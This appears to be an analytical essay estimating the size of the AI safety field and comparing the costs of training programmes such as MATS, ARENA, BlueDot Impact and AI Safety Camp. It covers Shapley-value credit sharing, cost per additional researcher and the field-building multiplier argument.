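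Overlap explains part of the excess. If every MATS alumnus in the field had also taken a BlueDot course, the two programmes would account for 1,000 different people instead of 1,350. But BlueDot's alumni would make up about 90% of the field, which is hard to believe because about 400 people already worked in it in 2022, when BlueDot had barely started teaching. Either BlueDot's count is too broad or McAleese's is too low, and there is evidence for both.

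In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot Impact said that around 1,000 of its roughly 5,000 graduates worked in "high-impact jobs". Its courses covered biosecurity as well as AI. The 2026 figure from 80,000 Hours is almost the same number, out of more than 7,000, but it is for AI safety alone. If the two figures come from the same list, some of those people probably don't work on AI safety. BlueDot's website now says that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". If that were true of all 10,000 alumni, it would mean 2,500 people, more than twice McAleese's estimate of the whole field, so "impactful" presumably covers many jobs that he would not count.

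McAleese's figure is probably low, because he had to guess at safety staff inside large companies. He lists 105 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which could hold two or three times that many. A commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising, and suggested that today's true number might be 1.5 to 2 times his count. McAleese replied that some of the rise came from adding organisations, which supports the commenter's point. The rest came from a simpler method that gives each organisation its current headcount for every year since its founding, which inflates the estimates for past years but not the current one.

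The field has also grown since the count. *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) estimates that deployed research talent grows by a factor of 1.25 a year, close to McAleese's growth rates. The table compares the two programmes' claims with several estimates of the field's size.

| Estimate of the field | People | The 1,350 claimed, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's 2025 count | 1,100 | 123% |
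| The same count, growing 25% a year until late 2026 | 1,450 | 93% |
| The 2025 count, if it misses a third of the field | 1,650 | 82% |
| The 2025 count, if it misses half of the field | 2,200 | 61% |
| "A few thousand", if that means 3,000 | 3,000 | 45% |

The last row takes its wording from 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. BlueDot's website uses the same phrase. If that estimate is right, the claims are plausible, though two programmes would still account for nearly half of the field.

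Fellowship numbers raise the same doubt. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 other fellows will train in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. If 80% of them found jobs in the field, as MATS says its alumni do, they would fill 1,840 posts. By McAleese's counts, the field added about 230 people a year between 2022 and 2025. Even if McAleese has missed half the field, most of these fellows must either leave it or take several fellowships, in which case each fellowship will count them.

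### One researcher and three programmes

Suppose a course costs $10,000 per person, a camp $20,000 and a fellowship $40,000. Someone goes through all three and becomes a researcher, and would not have done so if any one had been missing.

Each programme can truthfully say that the person would not have become a researcher without it, so the course reports a cost of $10,000 per additional researcher, the camp $20,000 and the fellowship $40,000. Adding up these reports gives three researchers for $70,000, or about $23,000 each, but the $70,000 produced only one researcher.

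The Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory, divides the credit so that the shares add up to one researcher. Each programme's share is the average of what it contributes across every possible order of adding the programmes one at a time. If the person needed all three programmes to become a researcher, the last one added gets all the credit in each order. Each programme comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third.

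In general, programme *i* out of *n* gets

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every group of programmes that excludes *i*, |S| is the number of programmes in the group, and v(S) is the number of researchers the group would produce alone. In the example, the last bracket is zero unless S contains both of the other programmes. The weight for that group is 2! × 0! / 3!, or one third.

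| | Cost | Researchers claimed, full credit | Cost per researcher, full credit | Shapley share | Cost per researcher, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course | $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 | 1/3 | $30,000 |
| Camp | $20,000 | 1 | $20,000 | 1/3 | $60,000 |
| Fellowship | $40,000 | 1 | $40,000 | 1/3 | $120,000 |
| All three | $70,000 | 3 | $23,300 | 1 | $70,000 |

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues for using the Shapley value in charity evaluation because it is the only formula with a few reasonable properties: the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and the order of contributions makes no difference. Ignoring order matters for training because the final programme before a job is the easiest one to credit. In Sempere's example, a government builds vaccination centres and a charity reminds parents to use them. The vaccinations needed both, so neither should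 get all the credit for coming second.

Equal shares make the fellowship look four times as expensive as the course, although the researcher needed both. Sempere sometimes treats each dollar as a separate contributor instead. All $70,000 was necessary here, so the course gets one seventh of the credit, the camp two sevenths and the fellowship four sevenths, and all three cost $70,000 per researcher. The change of method alone raises the course's figure from $30,000 to $70,000.

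The result also depends on who else counts as a contributor. The researcher was necessary too, and perhaps a mentor was as well. If there were five necessary contributors, each gets a fifth of the credit, and the course's cost per researcher rises to $50,000. Sempere gives the example of a life saved by four necessary parties that each spend $5,000. The cost per life is $5,000 if each party takes full credit and $20,000 under Shapley values, which is what the four spent in total. With 100 parties, the cost under Shapley values would be 100 times the full-credit cost. A programme that switches to Shapley values will therefore look worse than its competitors until they switch too.

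### When either programme would have been enough

Now suppose the person attends two bootcamps at $20,000 each, and either one would have been enough to make them a researcher. Each bootcamp gets zero counterfactual credit, because the person would have become a researcher without it. The credits add up to zero, although there is one researcher. Sempere compares this to calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time, so neither made a counterfactual difference.

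Suppose two bootcamps each spend $20,000 training the same researcher, and either alone would have been enough. Shapley values give each bootcamp half the credit, because the first one counted gets all of it and each is counted first in one of the two possible orders. The cost per researcher is then $40,000 for each bootcamp, which matches the total spending. But a funder deciding whether to close one bootcamp should use its marginal credit, which is zero, because closing it saves $20,000 and loses nobody as long as the other stays open. If two funders each reason this way and close both, the researcher is lost.

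Real routes often combine the two cases. Suppose a person needs the course and then either of two fellowships. The course has full counterfactual credit and each fellowship has none. Under Shapley values the course gets two thirds, because it completes a working route in four of the six orders in which the three programmes can be added. Each fellowship gets one sixth, because it completes a route only when it is added after the course and before the other fellowship.

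With three interchangeable fellowships, the course's share rises to 75% and each fellowship's falls to about 8%. Sempere finds the same split between an employer and three equally good applicants for one job. A programme's credit therefore shrinks whenever a similar one opens, even if its own training is just as good.

### Credit for the past and decisions about the next grant

Sempere argues that people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can do less good in total. In one example, Alice and Bob each have $1,000. If they fund a $2,000 project together, it produces 15 units of good, and each can claim all 15. If each funds a separate $1,000 project, they produce 20 units in total, but each can claim 10. Counterfactual credit therefore favours the joint project, even though it does less good. Shapley values favour the separate projects because they give each person 7.5 units for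 the joint project and 10 for a separate one.

The advice reverses if Bob has already paid. Alice can then complete the joint project and add 15 units, or fund her own and add 10. Her Shapley share of the joint project is still 7.5, so choosing by Shapley value would lead her to fund her own project, which adds less. Shapley values suit contributors who are still planning together, but someone responding to decisions others have already made needs the ordinary counterfactual.

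The same distinction applies to grants. A funder who values one more researcher at $50,000 should pay $40,000 for the fellowship if the course and the camp will run anyway, but should refuse to pay $70,000 for all three. A commenter on Savoie's post made this point with two organisations that each spend $6 and together raise $10. Funding one is worthwhile if the other will spend its $6 regardless, but funding both loses $2.

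Another commenter objected that Savoie was wrong to expect separate counterfactual claims to add up. Each claim compares the real world with a different imaginary one, so each can be true even if their sum exceeds the total. The objection is correct, but it doesn't help a donor who reads three annual reports and assumes that the researchers in them are different people. Savoie proposed that organisations publish how they calculate impact, use the same method and submit to outside evaluation.

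Some organisations claim only part of the credit for a career change. An 80,000 Hours staff member commented on Savoie's post that the organisation rarely claimed more than 30% of a career change, and usually treated its effect as bringing the change forward by six months to four years. 80,000 Hours is similarly cautious about BlueDot, assuming that its courses made each alumnus about 10% more likely to join the field, which comes to about 100 careers in total. This leaves some credit for other programmes, but each organisation picks its own fraction, so the fractions for one person may not add up to one.

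Calculating proper Shapley shares requires knowing whether the researcher would have joined the field under every combination of programmes, which is more information than any programme has. Three programmes have eight possible combinations, and ten have 1,024. With three, the researcher experienced only one combination. Asking whether they would have joined without each programme in turn covers three more, and the other four have to be guessed.

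Surveying people in the field is easier than surveying each programme's alumni, and it counts everyone once. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people working on AI safety, and over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. The survey doesn't show how many would have joined the field anyway.

A funder that supports every programme a researcher attended doesn't need to divide credit among them. Coefficient Giving funds both BlueDot and MATS, so it can add up its spending and count each researcher once. If the field grew by 25% from 1,100 people, the $150 million that its capacity-building team gave away in 2025 comes to about $550,000 for each person added, or about $270,000 if the field is twice as large as McAleese estimates. These figures are crude, because the money also supports people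 already in the field, work on other risks and recruits who will arrive later, and some of the growth would have happened without it. Still, they are many times the $12,000 to $30,000 that Holton and Yagudin calculated for AI Safety Camp.

### Whether training is a pipeline

Kidd thought it was often too hard to divide credit by Shapley value among programmes that train people in sequence, so he proposed judging each programme by how well it does its own stage. In his scheme, AI Safety Camp and MATS work on the same stage, turning people who understand the problem into people who can do research, win grants and get hired. Evaluators would measure how many people a programme moves through this stage, how much time it saves them, and how much money and how many mentor hours it uses. Funders would then give most to the stages that limit the flow of people and would speed up most with more money.

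Programmes already collect much of the data this method requires, but it works only if people pass through the stages in order and evaluators can tell where each person starts.

The AI Safety Camp organiser who replied to Kidd agreed that dividing credit was hard but rejected the idea of a pipeline, writing that this is "not how the world actually work[s]". People join the camp at very different points in their careers. One research lead from the previous year had joined someone else's project as an ordinary participant, which the organiser saw as lending expertise rather than moving backwards. Some participants are academics or software engineers who keep their jobs and want to try safety research on the side. The organiser also thought funnel diagrams make the camp and MATS look like better and worse versions of the same thing, but had no neat alternative.

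Holton, replying to Kidd, accepted that many camp participants go on to MATS and for that reason called the programmes "complements rather than substitutes". The organiser also called the camp complementary to MATS, but because it helps people whom MATS does not. If Holton's description fits a particular person, both programmes contributed and have to share the credit. There is no credit to divide if the organiser is right, because the programmes then have different alumni.

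Each description fits some people. The reader who went through the camp, the course and MATS followed Holton's sequence, although the course overlapped with the camp. A former participant wrote in a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that MATS could not have replaced the 2022 camp for them. AI Safety Camp and MATS could find out how common each case is by comparing their alumni lists, which would take much less work than estimating Shapley values.

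Kidd's rule for funders is useful even if the stages are untidy. In a 2025 post he described as "hot takes", he wrote that applications to be MATS fellows were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and applications to be mentors by 2.2, while the number of researchers in post grew by only 1.25. At those rates, fellowship applications would more than triple in two years, while the number of researchers would rise by just over half. On his rule, more money for introductory courses would mostly add fellowship applicants. Some of the rise in applications may come from the same people applying repeatedly, and Kidd runs a fellowship himself, so he benefits if funders favour that stage. But the next limit may come after fellowships, because there are too few senior people to supervise new hires.

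## Comparing costs across programmes

Published costs for AI safety programmes come from different years and use different definitions of success. The table divides each programme's cost per participant by the share of participants who went on to work in the field. For ARENA it uses the fourth round, because the grant in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) probably paid for that round alone. For direct grants it uses the Long-Term Future Fund's "upskilling" awards. None of the figures accounts for people who would have entered the field anyway.

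| | Cost per participant | Share placed | Cost per placed researcher | Mentor hours per participant | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $600–$3,000 | 10% (43 known jobs among 410 participants) | $6,000–$29,000 | 33–65, from project leads | Budgets proposed for 2024, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*; jobs to early 2025, AI Safety Camp |
| ARENA 4.0 | £7,450 ($9,600) | 12% (4 of 33) | £61,500 ($79,600) | blank | Autumn 2024, ARENA and Open Philanthropy |
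| MATS | about $50,000, without the extension | 80% | about $62,500 | 18, or about 32 with selection and extension | Cost 2023–24, from grants and accounts; jobs late 2025, MATS |
| BlueDot Impact | $490–$990 | 14% at most (nearly 1,000 of over 7,000) | at least $3,400–$6,900 | blank | Grant for 2024–26, Longterm Wiki; jobs 2026, 80,000 Hours |
| Direct grants | $53,000 a year | blank | blank | blank | January 2024, Holton and Yagudin |

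BlueDot looks cheapest per placed researcher and ARENA most expensive, but the two counted jobs at different times. ARENA counted full-time posts that participants had secured by the last day of a five-week course. BlueDot's total covers alumni who have had years to find work, and may include some who work on biosecurity. AI Safety Camp counted only the jobs its organisers happened to know about, so the share of its participants who found jobs is probably higher than reported.

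The programmes also differ in length. MATS spent roughly $5,000 per fellow per week on its 10-week winter 2023–24 programme. ARENA 4.0 spent about $1,900 per participant per week, and an upskilling grant costs about $1,000 a week. For the price of 10 weeks at MATS, a donor could pay someone to study alone, without a mentor, for most of a year.

### One ARENA round, three prices

ARENA's cost per person depends almost entirely on which participants are counted. The £245,895 grant works out to £7,450 for each of the 33 participants, or £61,500 for each of the four who had a full-time safety job by the end. ARENA also reported that another 24 were applying for such jobs or planning to. Including them with the four lowers the cost to £8,800 per person.

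The true figure is probably between the last two estimates. If half of the 24 eventually found safety jobs, each placed researcher would have cost about £15,400. ARENA surveyed participants on the last day, before anyone could know how many would find one.

Later rounds show how little the number of jobs on the last day reveals. The table takes its figures from ARENA's own reports.

| Round | Participants | Confirmed full-time safety posts | Held before ARENA began | Hiring processes that ARENA led to |
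|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, autumn 2024 | 33 | 4 | blank | blank |
| 5.0, spring 2025 | 28 | 8 | most | blank |
| 6.0, autumn 2025 | 27 | 4 | blank | at least 2 |
| 7.0, early 2026 | 29 | 0 | none to count | 1 |
| 8.0, summer 2026 | 26 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

A reader of the ARENA 4.0 report was surprised that four people had completed full hiring processes in about a month, and asked how ARENA had managed this and what the four would have done otherwise. Judging by later rounds, one possible explanation is that some of them already had offers when they arrived.

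Good Ventures lists £817,200 for the next grant, which probably paid for rounds 5.0 to 7.0. Those rounds ended with 12 confirmed posts, or £68,100 per post. But participants in round 5.0 already held most of their eight offers when they started, so at most seven of the 12 posts were new, and each new post cost at least about £117,000. Participants in round 7.0 gave the course the highest ratings of the five rounds, but none had a confirmed post, so that round's cost per immediate placement cannot be calculated.

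The last column of the table is closer to a count of additional researchers. The three most recent rounds had 82 participants, at least five of whom were in hiring processes that came about through ARENA. If all five were hired, and round 8.0 cost as much per head as the three before it, each of these jobs would have cost about £160,000 ($195,000). ARENA calls the two cases in 8.0 "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither person had yet been offered a job. The £160,000 estimate leaves out everyone the course helped to find work later.

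### ARENA's case for its own cost-effectiveness

When a reader asked for the ARENA 4.0 budget, its staff replied that they were confident the course was "among the most cost-effective" technical safety programmes. They cited the low marginal cost of a place and several other reasons.

One reason was that ARENA is highly selective, choosing the 33 from about 350 applicants, so everyone it admits could plausibly contribute to the field. This selection raises the share of participants who get safety jobs, but it probably lowers the share who needed ARENA to get them, because strong applicants have other ways into the field. In round 8.0, eight of the 26 were already working in AI safety or had come from another safety fellowship.

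The staff also pointed to the four jobs and the 24 people looking for one. The 24 job seekers are weak evidence, because participants had mostly made up their minds before they came. They rated their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them at 7.7 out of 10 at the start and 8.2 at the end.

The reader doubted that the course was a cheap way to test whether safety work suits someone. ARENA replied that only two of the 33 had become less sure, which it considered a low rate. This is a fair reply, because it means most of the money went on training people who stayed interested. But the reader was right that cheaper tests exist. One former participant in AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme that costs at most a third as much per person, learned there that policy research was the wrong choice.

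The best argument for ARENA is probably that it saves time for people who are already committed to AI safety. Counting how many participants have jobs on the last day doesn't measure this benefit.

### MATS with different shares of additional researchers

If 80% of fellows end up in safety work and a place costs $50,000, each placed researcher costs $62,500. The cost per additional researcher depends on what share of the placed fellows would not otherwise have entered the field, which nobody has measured. The table shows this cost for three possible shares. Its last column adds about $53,000 per starting fellow for the funded extension.

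| Placed fellows who would not otherwise have entered | Additional researchers per 100 fellows | Cost each, fellowship only | Cost each, with extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | $625,000 | $1.29 million |
| 25% | 20 | $250,000 | $515,000 |
| 50% | 40 | $125,000 | $258,000 |

The middle row may be the most reasonable guess, since 21% of the winter 2023–24 fellows named a technology job outside alignment as an alternative to MATS. Some of them might still have moved into AI safety a year or two later.

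The 80% figure is uncertain. MATS received 123 replies to its 2025 alumni survey and counted 446 past fellows a few months later. It warns that the respondents were mostly its more engaged and successful alumni, and treats their answers as an upper bound on its impact. If 80% of respondents work in the field but only 40% of the other alumni do, the overall share is 51% and the cost per placed researcher is $98,000.

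The definition of safety work affects the estimate about as much. In an earlier survey, 49% of MATS alumni were working or interning on alignment, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. The cost per placed researcher is $64,000 if both groups count and $102,000 if only the first does. Many of the independent researchers live on grants, so donors pay for them again after the fellowship.

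Hiring a MATS fellow also doesn't always make the field larger. In the 2025 survey, 30 alumni said MATS had strengthened their résumé and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. Both help a fellow beat other candidates, but the field gains nobody if the employer would otherwise have hired another capable person for the same safety job. ARENA describes the job market in technical safety as highly competitive, so this may happen often, and it would affect every row in the first table.

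### Whether AI Safety Camp is 50 times cheaper than MATS

In a comment under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a former participant in both the camp and MATS wrote that MATS had done more for them but that the camp was "probably about ~50x cheaper". They added that they had done no research into the question.

Another commenter checked the former participant's claim that MATS cost 50 times as much as the camp against the camp's own estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. That would put MATS at $600,000 to $1.5 million per new researcher, and the commenter asked whether the ratio still seemed right. One of the organisers replied that the former participant had probably meant the cost per participant. The camp costs $600 to $3,000 per participant, which would put MATS at $30,000 to $150,000, and the organiser guessed that MATS cost about $50,000.

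The organiser's reading fits the accounts. The ninth camp would have cost about $1,200 per participant if its organisers had been paid, and MATS cost about 40 times as much per participant. With the camp's low and high budgets, the ratio is 83 and 17 respectively.

The commenter's multiplication wasn't absurd, though. If the same share of researchers were additional in both programmes, MATS would also cost 40 times as much per additional researcher. At $50,000 a place, MATS would cost $600,000 per additional researcher if one fellow in 12 was additional, which is close to the 10% row in the table above.

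Whether the shares are similar depends on whom each programme admits. The former participant thought the camp was best for people without much experience who wanted to test their fit, whereas MATS and ARENA took people who were further along and more certain. MATS fellows are therefore much more likely than camp participants to end up in the field, but more of them would have got there anyway.

A critic in the same discussion thought the camp no longer attracted the best people because MATS had become more prestigious. The organiser agreed that the camp's participants were less able on average, but argued that anyone who thinks only programmes like MATS are worth running must believe both that only top talent matters and that MATS never rejects anyone worth accepting. Some people get into MATS after attending the camp, which suggests that MATS's selection misses people, at least at first.

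Another commenter guessed that the camp would be worth funding even for someone who put 80% on the view that only top talent matters, because it was so cheap. The arithmetic supports this. A place at the camp costs 1/40 as much as one at MATS, so the camp is better value if its average participant gains more than 1/40 as much as a MATS fellow. If there is only a 20% chance that such participants matter at all, they would need to gain more than 1/8 as much if they do matter.

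### When the ranking reverses

The next table sets the cost per placed researcher beside a rough cost per additional researcher.

| | Cost per placed researcher | Cost per additional researcher | Share taken as additional |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | at least $3,400–$6,900 | $34,000–$69,000 | 10% of those placed, an assumption by 80,000 Hours |
| AI Safety Camp | $6,000–$29,000 | $6,000–$60,000 | 5–10% of participants, estimated by Holton and Yagudin |
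| MATS | $62,500 | $125,000–$625,000 | 10–50% of those placed, assumed above |
| ARENA | $79,600 | about $195,000 | 6% of participants, if the hiring processes succeed |
| Direct grants | blank | at least $53,000 | every recipient, a generous assumption by Holton and Yagudin |

BlueDot is cheaper than AI Safety Camp per placed researcher, but the camp is probably cheaper per additional researcher. The ranking reverses entirely because 80,000 Hours assumes that 10% of the researchers BlueDot places are additional. If the share were 50%, BlueDot would cost $7,000 to $14,000 per additional researcher, near the cheap end of the camp's range.

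At $62,500 per placed researcher, ARENA 4.0 would need to place just over five people to match MATS. It had placed four by the programme's last day, so it ranks behind MATS, but it would rank ahead if two of the 24 people still looking for jobs were hired. Counting only researchers who would not otherwise have entered the field, MATS is cheaper than ARENA if they make up more than about a third of MATS's placed fellows.

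MATS costs less per additional researcher than AI Safety Camp only if almost every assumption favours MATS. Even at its higher budget and lower rate, the camp costs $60,000 per additional researcher. To match that, 83% of MATS fellows would have to be additional, but fewer than 83% work in the field at all. MATS could be cheaper if the camp's true rate is 1.6%, which Holton and Yagudin get by assuming that nobody who ignored their survey changed course. At its higher budget, the camp would then cost $187,000 per additional researcher, compared with $125,000 for MATS if half of its placed fellows were additional.

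Using marginal costs narrows the gap between MATS and the camp. MATS expected an extra place in summer 2024 to cost $24,400, or $61,000 per additional researcher if half of placed fellows are additional. This matches the camp's most pessimistic figure, although an extra participant at the camp would presumably also cost less than the average.

AI Safety Camp spends less money per placed researcher than MATS but takes more time from the people who supervise participants. It uses 315 to 620 hours of its project leads' time for each placed researcher, while MATS uses about 23 hours of contact with a mentor. The camp is still cheaper overall if a lead's hour is worth $30, a junior researcher's pay. If a MATS mentor's hour is worth $150, the camp becomes more expensive once a lead's hour is worth somewhere between $90 and $170. Few of the camp's leads earn that much, and they spend part of the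 time on research they wanted to do anyway, so most funders should still find the camp cheaper.

Whether grants or fellowships cost less per placed researcher depends on the share of grant recipients who end up in the field, which is blank in the first table. A year-long upskilling grant costs less per placed researcher than MATS if that share is at least 85%. Counting the MATS extension lowers the threshold to about 41%, because it raises the full cost of a placed fellow to about $129,000. Holton and Yagudin had no data on how many recipients stay.

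### Ranges without a method

Ranges such as $5,000 to $40,000 per career change also circulate without a stated budget, head count or date. A range that wide could describe almost any programme here. AI Safety Camp fits it whether one counts placed or additional researchers, at least on the headline estimate of $12,000 to $30,000. ARENA fits if career changes include people who are still applying, and BlueDot fits if they include every alumnus in the field. Readers can't check the range or tell when it is out of date without knowing which count it is based on.

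Cost figures given without a calculation spread easily, even from careful work. Holton and Yagudin show how they calculated $12,000 to $30,000, but later in their evaluation they put the cost of a new researcher at about $40,000 without showing how they got it. In his reply, Kidd then used $40,000 as the cost of producing a good new researcher.

### What programmes would need to publish

A funder could compare these programmes if each one published six numbers for every cohort:

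- total spending from all sources, including extensions and the market price of unpaid staff work;
- the number of people who started;
- the number of them who already worked in AI safety or had an offer to;
- the number who work in AI safety 18 months after the end, with the number whom the programme could not trace;
- the same 18-month count for applicants who narrowly missed a place;
- the hours that mentors or project leads spent on selection and supervision.

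ARENA already publishes the second number and most of the third. The count of rejected applicants would be the hardest to get, but without it nobody can separate the researchers a programme added from those who would have entered the field anyway. The follow-up need not be expensive. Arb Research traced 101 careers and ran a survey for $10,000, a fifth of the cost of one place at MATS.

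## The multiplier argument and its assumptions

Training programmes use donors' money and also years that their staff could have spent doing safety work themselves. The multiplier argument is about whether those years are well spent. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal gives the example of a person who nearly doubles their lifetime contribution by recruiting an equally talented friend. She adds that the argument depends on how good the person's own direct work would have been, and on how easy it is to convince people of similar talent.

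The multiplier argument is older than most AI safety training. 80,000 Hours' *Building effective altruism* applies it to donations. Someone who gives 10% of their income to effective charities does about twice as much good if they persuade a friend to do the same. The article's real example is Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income and by 2014 had given a little over $6 to effective charities for every $1 the organisation had spent.

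80,000 Hours overstated the case when it concluded that mobilising more people to take the best action is "always" more effective than just taking it. If more than about five of every six dollars would have gone to the same charities anyway, Giving What We Can would have done more good by donating its own budget.

### The argument as a formula

For a training programme, the argument comes to this:

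Multiplier = (people reached × added chance of entering × relative ability × discounted years) ÷ direct work given up

- **People reached** is the number of participants.
- **Added chance of entering** is how many percentage points the programme adds to the average participant's chance of joining the field.
- **Relative ability** is a recruit's productivity in direct work as a fraction of the field-builder's own.
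- **Discounted years** are the years a recruit works in the field, with later years counting for less.
- **Direct work given up** is the number of years of safety work the field-builder would otherwise have done.

In the friend example, one person is reached, the added chance is 100% and the relative ability is 1. Suppose both people would work for 40 years, and the persuading takes one year. The pair then do 79 years of direct work instead of 40, which is nearly double. The multiplier is 40 because it compares the 40 years gained only with the one year spent persuading, not with the whole career.

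Discounting shrinks both. At the Center for AI Safety's rate of 20% a year, an endless career that starts today is worth five present years. Someone who spends the first year persuading a friend keeps four of them, and the friend, who starts a year later, adds another four. The total is eight instead of five, and the multiplier is 4 because one year of persuasion adds four present years. If the persuasion might fail, it has to raise the friend's chance of starting the career by at least 25 percentage points to justify a year. If it takes only a month, less than two points is enough. Much of the force of Bergal's example comes from its assumption that persuasion takes "a little time".

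Suppose a field-builder gives up one year of research to run a course for 20 people. The course adds five percentage points to each participant's chance of entering the field, so it produces one additional researcher on average. Recruits are half as productive as the field-builder would have been, and each does five discounted years of work. The result is 20 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 research years for the one year given up.

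The table shows how far each term could move, with the others fixed, before the course only broke even.

| Term | Assumed value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 20 | 8 |
| Added chance of entering | 5 points | 2 points |
| Relative ability | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Discounted years | 5 | 2 |
| Direct work given up | 1 year | 2.5 years |

The terms are multiplied, so errors in them compound, even though each margin looks comfortable on its own. If the true values of the first four terms are each a fifth below their estimates, the multiplier falls from 2.5 to 1.02, which removes almost all of the gain.

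At a 20% discount rate, a recruit contributes five discounted years of research only by starting at once and never leaving. If 10% of recruits leave each year, the average falls to about 3.6 years. If they also take a year to become useful, it falls to 2.9 and the multiplier is 1.4. If they take three years, the multiplier is 0.9, which means the field-builder would have contributed more by staying in research.

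A commenter asked Bergal whether short AI timelines favour direct work. She replied that people often start doing useful work within a year of getting engaged, even some university students, so most field-building still looks very good to her, except work with high-school students. But a one-year wait doesn't guarantee that a programme breaks even. At a 40% discount rate, with the same 10% leaving and a one-year wait, the course's multiplier is about 0.65. To break even, it would have to add nearly eight points to each participant's chance, instead of two.

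The added chance is a net figure. A course that brings in two people who would have stayed out, and discourages one who would have joined, has added one person. 80,000 Hours warns that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, because they often have high standards and good alternatives.

The formula also leaves out the value of the work recruits give up. One commenter on Bergal's post asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should work on AI safety. A reader who values that work would subtract its value from the estimate. If a recruit's old job did half as much good as the new one, recruiting them does half as much good as the formula suggests.

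### Which participants the programme moves

The formula multiplies averages, which is safe only if the programme has the same effect on its strongest and weakest participants. 80,000 Hours describes talent as heavy-tailed, with top performers considerably more productive than their peers. If two of the 20 participants would be 3.2 times as productive as the field-builder and the other 18 only 0.2 times as productive, the average is still 0.5.

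If the course adds five points to everyone's chance of joining, the multiplier is 2.5 as before. If the two strongest people would have joined anyway, and the one additional researcher always comes from the other 18, the multiplier is 1. If the course affects only the top two, adding 50 points to each one's chance, the multiplier is 16. Even if a programme published its average effect and the average ability of its participants, readers couldn't tell which of these cases applied.

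The multiplier also depends on recruits working on something useful. A commenter on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* wrote that multiplier effects are difficult to get and easy to overestimate, because people tend to drift from the right problem to an easier one that doesn't matter. The commenter thought MATS had made this mistake by replacing mentors who worked on the hard problems.

Another commenter thought that the median MATS participant had become a worse contributor over the last few cohorts, even if they had become a better machine-learning researcher. Kidd disagreed, citing a fall in MATS's acceptance rate from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. He also said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding-test scores had all risen. The critic replied that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were applying for the prestige and the pay, and that mentors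 may increasingly be rating machine-learning skill.

Kidd and the critic are partly arguing about different things. Kidd's measures are good evidence of fellows' technical ability, but they don't show whether fellows choose important problems, and a recruit needs both skills. Someone who accepts the critic's view should use a lower value for the relative-ability term, which has a break-even value of 0.2.

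### The BlueDot example

80,000 Hours supports the argument with the example of BlueDot Impact. Nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni work full-time in safety, and 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot with 10% of those careers, or nearly 100. BlueDot had seven staff, so that is about 14 careers per staff member.

An additional 100 careers among 7,000 participants raises each participant's chance of such a career by about 1.4 percentage points on average. This is well below the five points in the hypothetical course, but BlueDot reached 1,000 people per staff member, compared with 20 in that course.

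80,000 Hours acknowledges in a footnote that the real figure is more complicated, citing future alumni, alumni who will take jobs later, alumni who will leave, and the work of people outside the staff, such as course facilitators, but it considers 100 a reasonable approximation. It does not discuss the 10% in the footnote, although the result changes in direct proportion to it. At 3% the courses would have added 30 careers, and at 1% they would have added 10, or 1.4 for each member of staff.

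The seven staff are also only part of the cost. The following estimate of the direct work given up rests on rough assumptions, since BlueDot's public figures don't break its costs down this way:

- **Staff, past and present:** seven people for each of the four years from 2022 to 2025, or 28 years.
- **Facilitators:** 1,000 discussion groups of seven, with 20 volunteer hours for each group. That is 20,000 hours, or 10 working years.
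- **Money:** $5 million spent by the time of the count, half of it on pay. At the $80,000 a year that Holton and Yagudin give for supporting a researcher, the other half would have paid for 31 years of research. Pay is left out because donors would also have had to pay the staff as researchers.

With recruits at half the staff's productivity and five discounted years each, as before, every added career is worth 2.5 research years.

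| Share of placed alumni who are additional | Careers added | Research years gained | Multiplier, staff only | With facilitators | With money too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 250 | 8.9 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 3% | 30 | 75 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 10 | 25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

BlueDot breaks even if about 2.8% of its placed alumni are additional, even with every cost included. That is a fairly low bar. The estimate also assumes that all staff and volunteers could have done safety research, which counts against BlueDot because anyone who could not have done so gave up no direct work.

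Other errors would weaken the case for BlueDot. The 1,000 may include people who don't work on AI safety, and other programmes trained some of the rest. If only half of the 1,000 should be counted and BlueDot had spent $15 million instead of $5 million, the break-even share would rise to about 10.5%, which is higher than 80,000 Hours assumes.

A high multiplier for BlueDot Impact's first seven people doesn't mean the next thirty will have one. BlueDot now has a team of 20 and plans to have 50 within a year. It has raised $71 million and awarded $12.6 million in grants. If all 50 could do research, the team would have to add 20 careers a year to make up for the research they gave up. Using 80,000 Hours' 10% figure, BlueDot added about 25 a year over its first four years, with a much smaller team. The new staff will also run grants and in-person programmes, which may add careers that a count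 of course alumni misses.

### Evidence that careers can be moved

The weakest term in this argument is the added chance of entering, which nobody has measured. Bergal's main evidence that it is substantial is a 2023 survey by her team of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to. When asked to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their current career path, 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

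| Influence | Respondents who listed it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 82 (25%) |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 (20%) |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 (12%) |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI risk and rationality | 37 (11%) |
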